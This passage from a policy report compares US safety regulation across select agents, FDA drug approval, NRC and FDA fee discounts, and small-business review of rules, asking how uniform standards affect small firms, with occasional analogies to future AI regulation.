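Regulators can't list an organism that nobody has discovered or engineered yet. One commenter on the 2024 proposal argued that lists no longer suit the threats the country faces, and wanted a tiered program based on risk. CDC replied that the law requires it to keep a list, but that it might add more tiers at the next review. Another commenter asked why the list left out the type of influenza that caused the 1957 pandemic, and CDC made no change.

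The list also covers genetically modified versions of the agents it names, and genetic material that can produce infectious forms of listed viruses. In 2021 the health department added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. But these additions are still based on known organisms. CDC acknowledged that new technology is making it easier to create dangerous agents synthetically, and said it would review the risks further.

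The Chemical Safety Board found the same weakness in the chemical lists, and Part 73 has no general duty clause for unlisted organisms. A risk-based trigger would cover more of these organisms, but a small firm might misjudge whether the rule applied to it, as it might with chemical reactions.

### Does the burden deter useful research?

*Brucella* is the main example of the opposite complaint, that the program covers too much. When CDC asked in 2020 about removing the bacteria from the list, 325 of 335 comments supported removing at least one species. USDA accepted that the rules had effectively prevented some vaccine trials, including trials that put vaccinated animals with infected ones. Few couriers would carry select agents, and a single shipment could cost a few thousand dollars. Without the listing, a laboratory needs a $150 permit to move *Brucella* between states.

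Many of these comments came from researchers and livestock groups that would benefit from the change, and neither agency measured how many studies the rules had prevented. USDA also said that more research followed the 2012 delisting of the fungus that causes valley fever. Some of that research might have happened anyway, since the disease was getting more attention in California. Still, the specific obstacles to *Brucella* trials are fairly convincing evidence that the rules held back some useful work.

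Even while an agent remains on the list, researchers can ask the agencies to exclude a weakened strain or a less potent form of a toxin from the rules, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *Exclusion Guidance Document* (2013) explains. They must supply scientific evidence that the strain or toxin doesn't pose a severe threat. The program publishes each exclusion, so a start-up can learn from one that a large university obtained. If anyone restores the strain's ability to cause disease, the full rules apply again.

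The two-yearly review is a weaker answer to both complaints, because it can take much longer than two years. In March 2020 the agencies asked for comments on removing *Brucella*, but they didn't remove it until January 2025. They can add an agent faster. The health department put the SARS hybrids on the list in November 2021 and published its final rule on them in March 2023.

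## Drug approval: the same proof of safety and effectiveness from every sponsor

With few exceptions, a company needs FDA's permission before it gives an experimental drug to its first volunteer, and again before it sells its first dose. Drug law has no exemption for small quantities like the one that lets a scientist keep a little ricin without registering.

### Permission to test and permission to sell

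According to eCFR's *Applicability*, FDA's rules on experimental drugs (21 CFR Part 312) apply to all clinical investigations of drugs that need approval, apart from listed exceptions. The person or company responsible for a study is its sponsor. FindLaw's *Requirement for an IND* reproduces the rule that a sponsor can't begin a study until it has an investigational new drug application (IND) in effect. The IND describes the earlier laboratory or animal tests, how the sponsor makes the drug, and what it plans to do to the volunteers.

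The IND takes effect 30 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA orders a clinical hold or lets the study start sooner. Until then, according to FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, no investigator may give the drug to anyone. A sponsor that hears nothing for 30 days can start the study. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations, Part 3*, its explanation of the 1987 rules, FDA acknowledged that the 30-day limit gives reviewers little time.

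The main exception depends on the study. A doctor can usually test an approved drug without an investigational new drug application (IND) if the results aren't meant to support a new use or new advertising and the study doesn't significantly increase the risk to patients.

Selling a drug triggers a separate requirement. Under section 505 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, reproduced in U.S. Code's *New drugs*, "no person" may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs* (2011) defines "person" to include individuals, partnerships, corporations and associations. A start-up that expects to treat 50 patients a year therefore needs approval just as a multinational with five million customers does. Some small firms pay lower fees, but they must meet the same standard.

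### What an applicant has to show

The applicant must show that the drug works, that it is safe, and that the company can make it reliably.

The Act requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations, on which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label says. These investigations are meant to separate the drug's effect from a placebo effect, biased observation or improvement that would have happened anyway. A trial normally compares patients who get the drug with similar patients who don't, assigns them at random, and hides from patients and doctors who got the drug. The sponsor must also choose a reliable measure of success and a sound method of analysis.

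Every drug has side effects, so FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended use. According to FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a riskier drug may need larger and more certain benefits. A trial can be big enough to prove that a drug works but too small or short to reveal its harms, so the sponsor may need to run another trial.

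The application must fully describe the manufacturing methods, facilities and controls. A start-up with no factory can hire another company to make the drug, but FDA can refuse approval if that company's factory is inadequate.

Any sponsor can ask FDA for a meeting to agree on the design of its main trials. FDA must put any agreement in writing. Once testing has begun, FDA can change the agreement only if the sponsor consents or if a substantial scientific issue essential to safety or effectiveness emerges. This protection probably helps small companies most, because they may have enough money for only one attempt.

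### What does change the evidence required

FDA accepts more uncertainty for some drugs than for others, citing the severity of the disease, the lack of other treatments and the rarity of the condition. It might accept a small trial, or a comparison with past patients instead of a control group, but the sponsor must still provide substantial evidence. A rare disease is generally one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. The legal definition also covers a more common disease if the company can't reasonably expect to recover a drug's cost from its US sales. Because this test depends on the drug's sales rather than the company's, a very large company can pass it.

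FDA has gone further for treatments tailored to very few patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance on such treatments, including genome editing, for genetic conditions whose biological cause is known. Whether the guidance applies therefore depends on how well scientists understand the disease.

Accelerated approval lets a sponsor rely on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a blood count that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. FDA approved the leukemia drug imatinib on this kind of evidence in 2001, and national death rates from the disease later fell sharply. Imatinib is one of the biggest successes, however, and other surrogates have proved misleading. FDA can require further trials after approving a drug and withdraw the approval if those trials fail to confirm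 the benefit.

An applicant can also rely on studies that someone else conducted. It must then state its position on any patents covering the earlier drug. If it challenges a patent and the owner sues within 45 days, FDA normally has to delay approval for up to 30 months.

Every generic company, large or small, has to show that its version of a medicine is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that the same active ingredient reaches the body at essentially the same rate and to the same extent. It doesn't have to prove again that the medicine works. RAPS's *Therapeutic equivalence* explains that FDA publishes codes for this equivalence in a list called the Orange Book.

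### One pivotal trial instead of two

A pivotal trial is the main test of whether a drug works. FDA long read the law as requiring at least two such trials, to check that the first result wasn't a fluke. Since 1997 the Act has let the agency accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" from other sources.

In February 2026 Martin Makary, then FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its center for biological products, announced that one trial would become the default for all new drugs. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) argued that scientists now understand much better how drugs work. FDA issued draft guidance in June on what could count as confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. If a sponsor has only early-phase evidence, its single trial has to be highly persuasive.

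A useless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial at the usual level of statistical significance. The chance of passing two is much lower:

one trial: 0.025 = 250 in 10,000

two trials: 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or about 6 in 10,000

Prasad and Makary accept this arithmetic but say it matters most when companies test substances with little biological promise. Suppose 1,000 drugs each go through one trial, and a trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works. If only 100 of the drugs work, then

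useless drugs that pass: 900 × 0.025 = 22.5

effective drugs that pass: 100 × 0.9 = 90

share of passing drugs that are useless: 22.5/112.5 = 20 percent

If 500 of the 1,000 work, the share falls to 12.5/462.5, or 2.7 percent. So one trial may be enough for a drug with strong science behind it but far too little for one that is unlikely to work. The draft guidance therefore lets FDA ask for a stricter significance level when scientists don't understand the disease or the drug well.

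The new default does not depend on the sponsor's size. FDA may still want a second trial if the drug's mechanism is unclear, if the trial measured only a short-term or surrogate outcome, or if it left out many of the patients who would take the drug.

Even so, the same rule can require more new evidence from a newcomer than from an established company. An established company can use the trials behind its earlier approvals as confirmatory evidence, while a start-up with its first drug has no such trials. The start-up can sometimes rely on another company's results, but this may lead to patent disputes and delay. For a biological product such as an antibody, it would need permission to use the other company's data, or would have to apply for approval of a close copy instead.

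Dropping the two-study requirement may change little in practice. About 60 percent of first-of-a-kind drugs approved in each of the last five years relied on a single study, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). Janet Woodcock, a former head of FDA's drug center, told the Associated Press, the article's source, that the new policy will mainly affect drugs for common diseases, because FDA was already approving cancer and rare-disease drugs on one trial.

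Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting a new drug was one, and worried that the evidence had become weaker. The number of studies can't show whether it has, because two badly designed trials can mislead in the same way. Critics also doubt that FDA is applying a consistent policy. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* quotes an objection that the one-trial policy doesn't fit with the agency's recent rejections of drugs for lack of evidence.

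Lawyers disagree about how far FDA can go without Congress. Some told STAT (*FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*) that it isn't clear whether the agency can ignore the two-trial standard altogether. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) says the draft might in effect make FDA justify asking for a second trial. Comments closed on September 22, 2026, and FDA does not seem to have issued a final version by mid-November. Makary has left the agency, and industry leaders at a November meeting on rare diseases wanted a framework that would outlast the current administration, according to Legal 500's *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026).

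### The New England Compounding Center

Pharmacies have long made some medicines themselves, such as a liquid version of a drug for a child who can't swallow pills. This is called compounding, and it would be impractical if every mixture needed clinical trials. In 1997 Congress exempted compounded drugs from FDA approval on certain conditions, chiefly that the pharmacy made them for individual patients with prescriptions.

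The New England Compounding Center, in Framingham, Massachusetts, had a state pharmacy license but operated like a drug manufacturer. Its products included methylprednisolone acetate, a steroid that doctors inject near the spine for back pain. The company made the steroid in large batches and shipped it to clinics around the country. Some clinics sent lists of made-up patient names to make their orders look like prescriptions.

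On September 18, 2012, a doctor in Tennessee told the state health department about a patient with fungal meningitis who had recently had a steroid injection. Investigators found more cases and traced them to three contaminated batches of the steroid. The company had sent more than 17,000 vials from these batches to 76 clinics in 23 states, and doctors had injected almost 14,000 people with the drug.

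CDC counted 753 infections in 20 states and 64 deaths. Federal prosecutors later put the toll at 793 patients, more than 100 of whom had died. When FDA tested 50 sealed vials from one batch, it found microbes in all 50. The company had sterilized the drug for too short a time and shipped some of it before sterility test results came back. A jury acquitted its head pharmacist, Barry Cadden, of murder but convicted him of racketeering and fraud, and he eventually received a federal sentence of 14 and a half years.

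FDA had known of problems at the company since 2002 and had sent it a warning letter in 2006. The agency told Congress that conflicting court rulings had left its power over compounding pharmacies unclear, but some members replied that it already had enough power to act. Both sides may be partly right. A company making drugs in bulk without real prescriptions didn't qualify for the exemption, but FDA had to prove that case by case, and it had left most supervision to the state.

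### How the 2013 law divided pharmacies from outsourcing facilities

Congress responded with the Drug Quality and Security Act of November 2013. It kept the exemption for traditional pharmacies in section 503A of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and added section 503B, which created a category of "outsourcing facilities" that can make sterile drugs in bulk for hospitals and clinics.

| | Pharmacy (503A) | Outsourcing facility (503B) | Ordinary drug manufacturer |
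|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription for a named patient | Required | Not required | Not required |
| FDA approval of each new drug | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Federal manufacturing standards | Exempt | Apply | Apply |
| Main supervisor | State pharmacy board | FDA | FDA |

An outsourcing facility must register with FDA each year, report what it makes and any serious side effects, and accept risk-based inspections. A ten-person company that fills syringes for hospitals without prescriptions must follow these rules or get its drugs approved, while a pharmacy chain with 50,000 employees can use section 503A when it mixes a cream for a named patient.

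Registration is voluntary, but a company that makes drugs in bulk without registering falls under the full approval rules, so it can't lawfully avoid both sets of duties. The law's reliance on prescriptions is weaker, because a prescription is only a rough sign of scale. A pharmacy can fill a huge number of individual prescriptions and still count as a pharmacy, although the law restricts some sales to other states.

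Demand for weight-loss drugs tested this line. While semaglutide was in shortage, compounders could make copies for very large numbers of patients. In February 2025 FDA declared the shortage over, then gave pharmacies about two months and outsourcing facilities about three to stop making them. If a law required approval before an AI model's release but exempted custom versions for single customers, use of that exemption might grow in the same way.

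### Does a uniform standard favor large companies?

A single pivotal trial may cost $30 million to $150 million, according to Prasad and Makary, and bringing a new drug to market takes more than seven years on average. A $100 million trial would use up two-thirds of the money of a start-up that has raised $150 million, but only 0.5% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales.

Some evidence suggests that the standard hurt small firms. Economist Lacy Glenn Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) found that FDA regulation had sharply reduced research productivity at smaller American drug companies. The largest companies lost much less productivity and gained sales because they had fewer competitors. The study covers the decades around the 1962 law, before venture capital and contract research firms made it easier for small companies to run trials.

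Small companies now do much of the industry's research. The Congressional Budget Office reported in 2021 that firms with annual revenue below $100 million had developed about a third of the new drugs approved since 2009. Firms with revenue below $500 million accounted for more than 70 percent of the nearly 3,000 drugs in phase III, the last stage of testing before most applications. These figures are evidence against the claim that only large companies can meet the standard. They don't prove that the standard is harmless to small firms, because they leave out drugs that companies dropped for lack of money.

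Many small firms get their drugs approved with the help of a larger partner. In the same report, companies with revenue of at least $1 billion accounted for more than half of the drugs approved since 2009 but had initially developed only about 20 percent of those in phase III. The two figures cover different drugs, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how many changed hands, but it suggests that large companies often buy or license drugs that small ones began developing. BioNTech, for example, had never brought a product to market when it joined with Pfizer, which ran the main trial of their COVID-19 vaccine. BioNTech holds the US license, so a count of license holders wouldn't show how much it relied on Pfizer.

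Applicants of any size often fail at first. Leonard Sacks and colleagues at FDA studied 302 new drugs whose sponsors first applied between 2000 and 2012:

approved on first review: 151/302 = 50 percent

approved eventually: 222/302 = 74 percent

The drugs that were approved on a later attempt took a median of 435 extra days. These figures combine small and large sponsors, so they don't show whether small sponsors have a lower first-cycle approval rate. They might, since first-time applicants have less experience with FDA's expectations. Even if the rates are equal, a delay of more than a year could bankrupt a company with one drug, while a multinational could rely on income from its other products.

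FDA has mostly responded by making the process easier to follow, with help that is all open to large companies too. In June 2026 it opened a website and a contact center for sponsors planning first trials in people. It noted that the requirements are particularly hard for smaller companies without large regulatory teams (FDA, 2026). It also said that some companies had been submitting more manufacturing data than a first trial requires, and that submitting only what is needed could save them 6 to 12 months. In September it changed its rules to make clear that sponsors can use suitable non-animal methods for early safety tests, without changing the standard of evidence (FDA, 2026).

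## Lower fees for small firms at the NRC and the FDA

The NRC and the FDA both give many small firms a discount on fees without relaxing the safety standard. The NRC charges most of its licensees an annual fee. The FDA charges a start-up to review its clinical trial results, unless the start-up qualifies for a waiver.

### How the NRC sets its ordinary fees

The NRC's budget for fiscal year 2026 was $971.5 million, of which it had to recover about $818.8 million in fees, according to the agency's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). It expected to collect $188.2 million by billing for specific work, such as license reviews and inspections, and the rest through annual fees.

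About 2,200 holders of materials licenses, such as hospitals and companies that X-ray welds, share $47.3 million of the annual fees. For each category of license, the NRC uses the formula

annual fee = 1.36 × (A + I/P) + 2.09 × (I/P)

where A is the application fee, I is the average cost of an inspection, and P is the number of years between routine inspections. It then adds a very small charge for waste. Suppose a category has an application fee of $10,000 and an inspection takes 20 hours at the NRC's rate of $337 an hour, or $6,740:

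inspection every two years: 1.36 × 13,370 + 2.09 × 3,370 = about $25,200

inspection every year: 1.36 × 16,740 + 2.09 × 6,740 = about $36,900

The NRC inspects riskier licensees more often, so the ordinary fee depends partly on the hazard. It also depends on how many licensees share the NRC's general costs. Connecticut took over the licensing of its own users at the end of fiscal 2025. That left about 100 fewer licensees to share those costs, which helped push up the fee in every materials category.

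### What a small irradiator company saves

A small entity pays at most $5,800 a year for each category of license it holds, and the smallest pay at most $1,100.

| Kind of licensee | Pays at most $5,800 | Pays at most $1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Service company or nonprofit, by annual receipts | $555,000 to $8 million | Less than $555,000 |
| Manufacturer or private educational institution, by employees | 35 to 500 | Fewer than 35 |
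| Local government, by population | 20,000 to 49,999 | Fewer than 20,000 |

A subsidiary of a large entity can't use these limits. A licensee that qualifies must certify its status every year on NRC Form 526, and it may get a bill for the balance if it files late.

The saving can be large for a company that runs an irradiator, a machine that sterilizes products with gamma rays. The annual fee is $14,400 for a license to hold up to 10,000 curies and $120,300 for a license to hold more. Suppose a company with $6 million in annual receipts sterilizes syringes for other firms. Its saving depends on which license it needs:

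up to 10,000 curies: $14,400 − $5,800 = $8,600, or 60 percent

above 10,000 curies: $120,300 − $5,800 = $114,500, or 95 percent

If the company holds 500,000 curies of cobalt-60, the discount is worth almost 2 percent of its receipts. Its safety duties stay the same:

- Under 10 CFR Part 20, it must generally keep each worker's dose below 5 rem a year and the dose to any member of the public below 0.1 rem.
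- Under Part 36, the rules for irradiators, opening the door to the radiation room must send the source back behind its shield. A second, independent system must detect anyone who gets in. The company also needs trained operators and written emergency procedures.
- Under Part 37, it owes the strictest security duties, because it holds more than 600 times the Category 1 threshold of 810 curies.

A multinational with the same irradiator would have the same duties and pay $120,300.

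The limit helps some small firms much less. A license for certain industrial gauges costs $3,800 a year, which is below $5,800, so only firms in the lowest band save anything on it.

### Why the relief does not follow radioactivity

Because of the limit, a small firm's fee no longer depends on the hazard. The sterilizing company, with 500,000 curies, pays $5,800, while a large company with 9,000 curies pays $14,400.

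The NRC considered other ways to help small entities, including basing fees on the amount of radioactivity a licensee holds or on how often it uses the material. It decided that a maximum fee was still the most appropriate and effective option, citing its staff's expertise and earlier reviews (NRC). The notice gives no fuller explanation. One likely problem with basing fees on radioactivity is that they would reflect how much harm a source could do rather than what its owner can afford, so a small company with a strong source would get little or no relief, although it faces the highest fee.

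Some other NRC discounts depend on what the licensee does. Nonprofit educational institutions generally pay no annual fee, except on licenses that cover treating people, selling services, distributing radioactive products or working under a government contract, according to eCFR's *Annual Fees for Reactor Licenses and Fuel Cycle Licenses and Materials Licenses*. So a university with a large endowment can pay nothing for a teaching laboratory, while a two-person company that checks pipeline welds pays $1,100. The NRC can also exempt any materials licensee from the annual fee if the fee is not a fair share of the agency's costs.

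### Cheaper reviews for advanced reactors

The NRC also offers a lower hourly rate to applicants for advanced reactors, whatever their size. Congress created the discount in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. It took effect in October 2025, and the rate for fiscal 2026 is $154 an hour instead of $337. The lower rate covers the salaries and benefits of the staff in the reactor safety program but leaves out overhead and other support costs. If a review took 20,000 hours, the applicant would save

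20,000 × ($337 − $154) = $3.66 million

The lower NRC rate subsidizes a technology, regardless of the firm's size. A utility with 20,000 employees would save as much as a start-up with 30, and a small company that wanted to build an older design would pay the full rate. In fiscal 2026 the NRC set aside $19.4 million for the costs that the lower rate leaves out, compared with $10.4 million for fees not recovered from small entities.

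Once a reactor is running, the annual fee doesn't depend on the owner's size either. The fee for an existing power reactor is $5,554,000, plus $325,000 for spent fuel and decommissioning. No small modular reactors are operating yet, but their fee will rise with the total heat the reactors on a site can produce, up to the fee for a large reactor (eCFR).

### FDA's discounts for drugs and devices

The FDA charges $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027 to review a drug application that needs clinical data, and half as much for one that doesn't. Once it approves the drug, the company owes $416,857 a year for each product. Different strengths of a drug count as separate products, but a company pays for at most five per application.

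A small business can have the application fee for its first drug waived. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a small business for this purpose as one with fewer than 500 employees, counting those of its affiliates, and no approved drug on the market. An affiliate is a company that controls the applicant, that the applicant controls, or that has the same controlling owner. The company must request the waiver in writing no later than 180 days after the fee is due, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

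The FDA can also waive fees when necessary to protect public health, or when a fee would be a significant barrier to innovation because of the company's limited resources or other circumstances. A drug intended only for a rare disease is exempt from the application fee regardless of the company's size.

For medical devices the discount is usually 75 percent, and a small company can use it repeatedly.

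| FDA fee, fiscal 2027 | Standard | Small firm | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug application with clinical data | $4,600,753 | $0 for the first application | Fewer than 500 employees and no approved drug on the market |
| Full device application | $636,732 | $159,183 | Receipts below $100 million |
| Notice that a device is equivalent to one already on sale (510(k)) | $28,653 | $7,163 | Receipts below $100 million |

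The table uses FDA's rates as listed by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. Under these rates, the device discount is half the standard fee only for some minor filings, although Lachman Consultants describes the discount in general as half.

FDA's small-business tests for device fees count the receipts of affiliates, and a company must qualify again each year. A company with receipts below $30 million may pay nothing for its first premarket application. If paying would cause financial hardship, a company with receipts below $1 million can ask FDA to waive its annual registration fee, but not the fee for its first registration (Lachman Consultants).

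A device company with $90 million in receipts counts as small at the FDA, but a service company with $9 million would be too big for the NRC's reduced fees. At $100 million in receipts, the FDA's fee for a full application rises by $477,549. The change is abrupt, as it is at a chemical threshold, but it affects only what the company pays.

### Generic drugs: a fee that depends on approvals held

Makers of generic drugs pay an annual program fee that depends on how many approved generic applications they own. PolicyRisk's *Generic Drug Fees Could Reach Nearly Two Million Dollars* gives the tiers, and RAPS the rates for fiscal 2027:

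| Approved generic applications | Annual program fee |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $192,729 |
| 6 to 19 | $770,916 |
| 20 or more | $1,927,291 |

FDA also counts affiliates' approvals, so a company can't reach the lowest tier by spreading 20 approvals across four subsidiaries. The number of approvals is harder to dispute than the number of employees, because FDA has its own record of the approvals it issued.

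The number of approvals doesn't measure sales, though. A company with five best-selling generics pays a tenth of what a company with 20 obscure ones pays. A sixth approval also adds $578,187 a year to the fee, which could be more than the company earns from a medicine with few patients. The company might then sell or give up an approval, even though patients would benefit from having another supplier.

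The fee for submitting a new generic application is $375,684, and small companies get no discount on it.

### Who pays for the discounts

Taxpayers cover most of the NRC's fee relief for small entities. In fiscal 2026, the agency did not recover $10.4 million from these entities, about 1 percent of its budget. The NRC subtracts this amount before calculating licensees' fees, so it doesn't add the shortfall to larger companies' fees.

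At FDA, other companies pay. The agency sets the application fee so that applications bring in 20 percent of the program's target revenue, and it divides that amount by the number of applications it expects to pay, as Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) explains. Each waiver reduces that number and so raises the fee for everyone else. Suppose FDA needs $300 million from applications and expects 65 to pay in full, while another 10 have waivers:

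with the waivers: $300 million / 65 = $4.6 million each

without them: $300 million / 75 = $4.0 million each

These figures are invented, but the fee in the first line is close to the real one. Large companies can easily absorb an extra $0.6 million, but a 50-person company with its second drug also pays the full fee and helps pay for another start-up's waiver.

Device discounts probably have the same effect, since FDA adjusts those fees to reach a revenue target as well.

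### How the relief compares with the cost of complying

For a drug company, the fee is a small part of the cost of getting approval. Measured against Prasad and Makary's low and high estimates for a single pivotal trial, the waiver is worth

$4.6 million / $30 million = 15 percent

$4.6 million / $150 million = 3 percent

The saving is a smaller share of the company's total costs than these percentages, because the company must also pay for laboratory work, earlier trials and manufacturing. Annual program fees then gradually offset the saving. At the 2027 rate, a company with one product would pay about $4.6 million in these fees over 11 years.

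The NRC's discount is probably a larger share of the total for some licensees, but it also leaves most of the work to the firm. The NRC values a licensee's staff time at $148 an hour when it estimates the cost of reading the fee rule. At that rate, the sterilizing company's saving would pay for

$114,500 / $148 = about 774 hours

That is less than 40 percent of one full-time job, and the company has to train operators, test its safety systems and guard the source all year.

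### Is fee relief worth having?

The discount is easiest to justify for very small firms with high fixed costs. Suppose the two-person weld-checking company has $400,000 in annual receipts. The ordinary license fee is $34,300, or 8.6 percent of its receipts, and it also has to pay for equipment such as cameras and trucks. With the discount it pays $1,100, or 0.3 percent. For a company with $40 million in receipts, the full fee would be less than 0.1 percent. Without the discount, some small companies might leave the market, and their customers would have fewer suppliers.

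The timing of the FDA's application fee strengthens the case for a discount. The fee is due when a start-up submits its first drug, after it has paid for the trials and before it has anything to sell, so even a fee that is small compared with the trials could be hard to pay. But neither agency seems to have measured how many firms enter or survive because of its discounts, so the benefit to competition is plausible but unproven.

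One objection is that companies should pay what it costs to regulate them, and a small firm's irradiator may take as many hours to inspect as a large firm's. A firm that pays $5,800 instead of $120,300 also has less reason to limit its cobalt, but this concern is fairly weak because cobalt is expensive and the security rules already give the firm a reason to hold less. The lower fees also cost taxpayers little.

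The measures of size are harder to defend. A biotech company with 60 employees and $1 billion from investors gets the drug waiver, while a struggling company with 600 employees doesn't. Counting affiliates doesn't solve this, because affiliation depends on control rather than funding. A start-up can take a large payment from a multinational in exchange for rights to its drug and still qualify, as long as the multinational doesn't control it.

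Cutting fees could also weaken safety indirectly if it left the regulator with less money for reviews. Some commenters raised a similar worry about the NRC's new limits on what it can bill for a review, which apply to applicants of any size from October 2026. They feared that staff would be reluctant to work on a review that might go over the limit. The NRC disagreed and said it would finish such reviews without charging the applicant for the excess, unless the applicant had caused it. A discount is therefore safest when someone else reliably makes up the difference, and the same would be true of cheaper audits for small AI developers.

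Congress can soon reconsider the drug waiver, because FDA's authority to collect these fees expires in September 2027. FDA published draft terms for the next five years in August 2026, with comments due in mid-October, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Saving start-ups time may help them more than a larger discount would. A company that spends $2 million a month would save $12 million by finishing six months earlier, more than twice what it saves from the waiver.

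## How small-business review shapes safety rules

Fee discounts help small firms once a rule exists, while the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 is meant to help them while an agency is still writing it. The Act requires federal agencies to study how a proposed rule would affect small entities and to consider ways to reduce the burden on them. It doesn't require a lighter standard, so an agency can complete every step and still hold a 12-person firm to the same requirements as a multinational.

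### The steps under the Act

The agency first asks whether the rule would have "a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities". If it wouldn't, the agency can certify that and skip the main analysis. OSHA's procedures require it to publish the certification and the facts behind it. The Act doesn't define "significant" or "substantial", so agencies choose their own tests, often by comparing a rule's cost with 1 percent and 3 percent of a firm's revenue. The underlying data can be poor. For example, USDA counted every veterinary firm as large in its analysis of the select agent changes.

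An agency that can't certify a rule must publish an initial analysis with the proposal. This estimates how many small entities the rule would cover and what they would have to do. It also describes alternatives that would achieve the law's purpose at a lower cost to them. The Act lists four kinds:

- different requirements or later deadlines for small entities
- simpler requirements
- performance standards, which set a result, instead of design standards, which prescribe a method
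- an exemption from all or part of the rule

An agency must consider exempting small firms from a rule, but only if the exemption is consistent with the law that authorizes the rule. This condition makes an exemption hard to justify in a rule on chlorine, because a small firm's tank can release as much gas as a large firm's.

The agency publishes a final analysis with the final rule. In it, the agency must respond to comments, describe what it did to reduce the burden, and explain why it rejected the other significant alternatives. In one such analysis, the NRC rejected fees based on radioactivity.

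Within ten years of a rule taking effect, the agency must review it if it significantly affects many small entities, and decide whether to keep, change or withdraw it. Since 1996, small entities have also been able to challenge an agency's compliance with the Act in court, usually within a year. The court can send the rule back or delay its enforcement against small entities. It reviews whether the agency made a reasonable effort to do the analysis, not whether the agency chose the least burdensome option. In 1998, a federal court in Florida found that the government had no adequate basis for certifying that its shark-fishing quotas would not significantly affect many small entities. The court ordered a new analysis but left the quotas in force.

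Courts have also held that an agency needs to count only the small entities it would regulate directly. If EPA relaxes a rule for a chemical plant, it doesn't have to count a small restaurant across the road, even though an explosion at the plant could destroy the restaurant.

### Review panels and the Office of Advocacy

The Small Business Regulatory Enforcement Fairness Act of 1996 requires OSHA and EPA to convene a review panel before proposing most rules, unless they can certify that the rule won't have a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities, as EPA's *Small Business Advocacy Review (SBAR) Panels* explains. Congress later extended this requirement to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The panel consists of officials from the agency, the White House budget office and the SBA's Office of Advocacy. It has 60 days to consult representatives of small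 businesses, nonprofits and towns that the rule might affect and to write a report.

Congress created the Office of Advocacy in 1976 as an independent office within the SBA to represent small businesses inside the government. Under the 1980 Act, it also looks after the interests of small nonprofits and local governments. Its positions can differ from the administration's. Clark (2023), then its deputy chief counsel, told Congress that his testimony did not necessarily reflect the administration's views and that he had not sent it to the White House budget office for clearance.

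OSHA generally notifies Advocacy at least 60 days before convening a panel and describes the small entities that the rule might affect. Advocacy then helps choose the representatives, sits on the panel and comments on the proposal. If a small entity sues, Advocacy can file a brief. It can't veto a rule, but the agency must respond to its comments in the final regulatory flexibility analysis. No panel member is specifically assigned to speak for workers or neighbors, though OSHA's and EPA's own mission is to protect them.

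### OSHA's panel on Process Safety Management

After the 2013 explosion in West, Texas, President Obama ordered OSHA to look for ways to modernize its Process Safety Management (PSM) standard. OSHA convened a small-business review panel on June 2, 2016, which finished 60 days later, on August 1. According to OSHA, the topics included reactive chemicals, storage tanks, outside audits and studies of safer technology. The panel scheduled five teleconferences. Anyone could listen, but only panel members and the small entity representatives could speak.

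OSHA held the panel unusually early, before it had drafted text for every change or estimated total costs, total benefits or how many firms already complied. Small firms could therefore influence the basic design, but without knowing what the whole revision would cost them.

OSHA did estimate the reach of some individual changes. One would have narrowed the exception for flammable liquids in atmospheric tanks so that only petroleum wholesalers could use it. SAFTENG's *OSHA's impact statement on Clarifying Atmospheric Storage Tank Exemption* reproduces an estimate that this would bring 656 more entities, with 38,504 employees, under PSM:

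38,504/656 = about 59 employees each

An average of 59 suggests that many of them were small, but the estimate doesn't show how many because it covers firms of every size.

The American Coatings Association, two of whose member companies advised the panel, summarized the panel's report in *Small Business Advocacy Review Panel Issues Report on OSHA's Proposed PSM Changes* (2016). The panel advised OSHA to make only necessary changes and to replace the proposed study of safer technology with performance-based standards. It doubted that some chemicals OSHA might list were hazardous enough to list. Some companies wanted a lighter program for sites whose risks came mainly from storing chemicals. The association opposed much of the proposed changes, so its summary may emphasize the objections.

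These requests were mostly about the hazard. A lighter program for storage, for example, could help a multinational's warehouse as much as a family firm's.

OSHA has not proposed a revised standard since then, so no firm has received either relief or new duties. Its 2017 guide, *Process Safety Management for Small Businesses*, confirms that every element of PSM applies to a small firm the rule covers, but it suggests ways to save work. For example, a paint maker whose batches differ only in pigment may be able to use one hazard analysis for all of them. Small and medium-sized firms can also get free, confidential advice from OSHA's consultation program.

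### EPA's panel on the Risk Management Program

EPA convened its small-business review panel on the Risk Management Program (RMP) rule on November 4, 2015, and completed it on February 19, 2016, according to EPA's *SBAR Panel*. The agency published its proposal 24 days later, which left little time to redesign the rule. EPA responded to many of the panel's suggestions by asking for public comment on them.

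In the proposal, EPA (2016) counted 12,542 sites in the program, of which small entities owned 4,910, or 39 percent. It estimated that a small entity would pay $808 for a simple site that relied on the local fire department, and up to $44,650 for a complex site that had fewer than 20 workers, handled its own emergencies and had to study safer technology.

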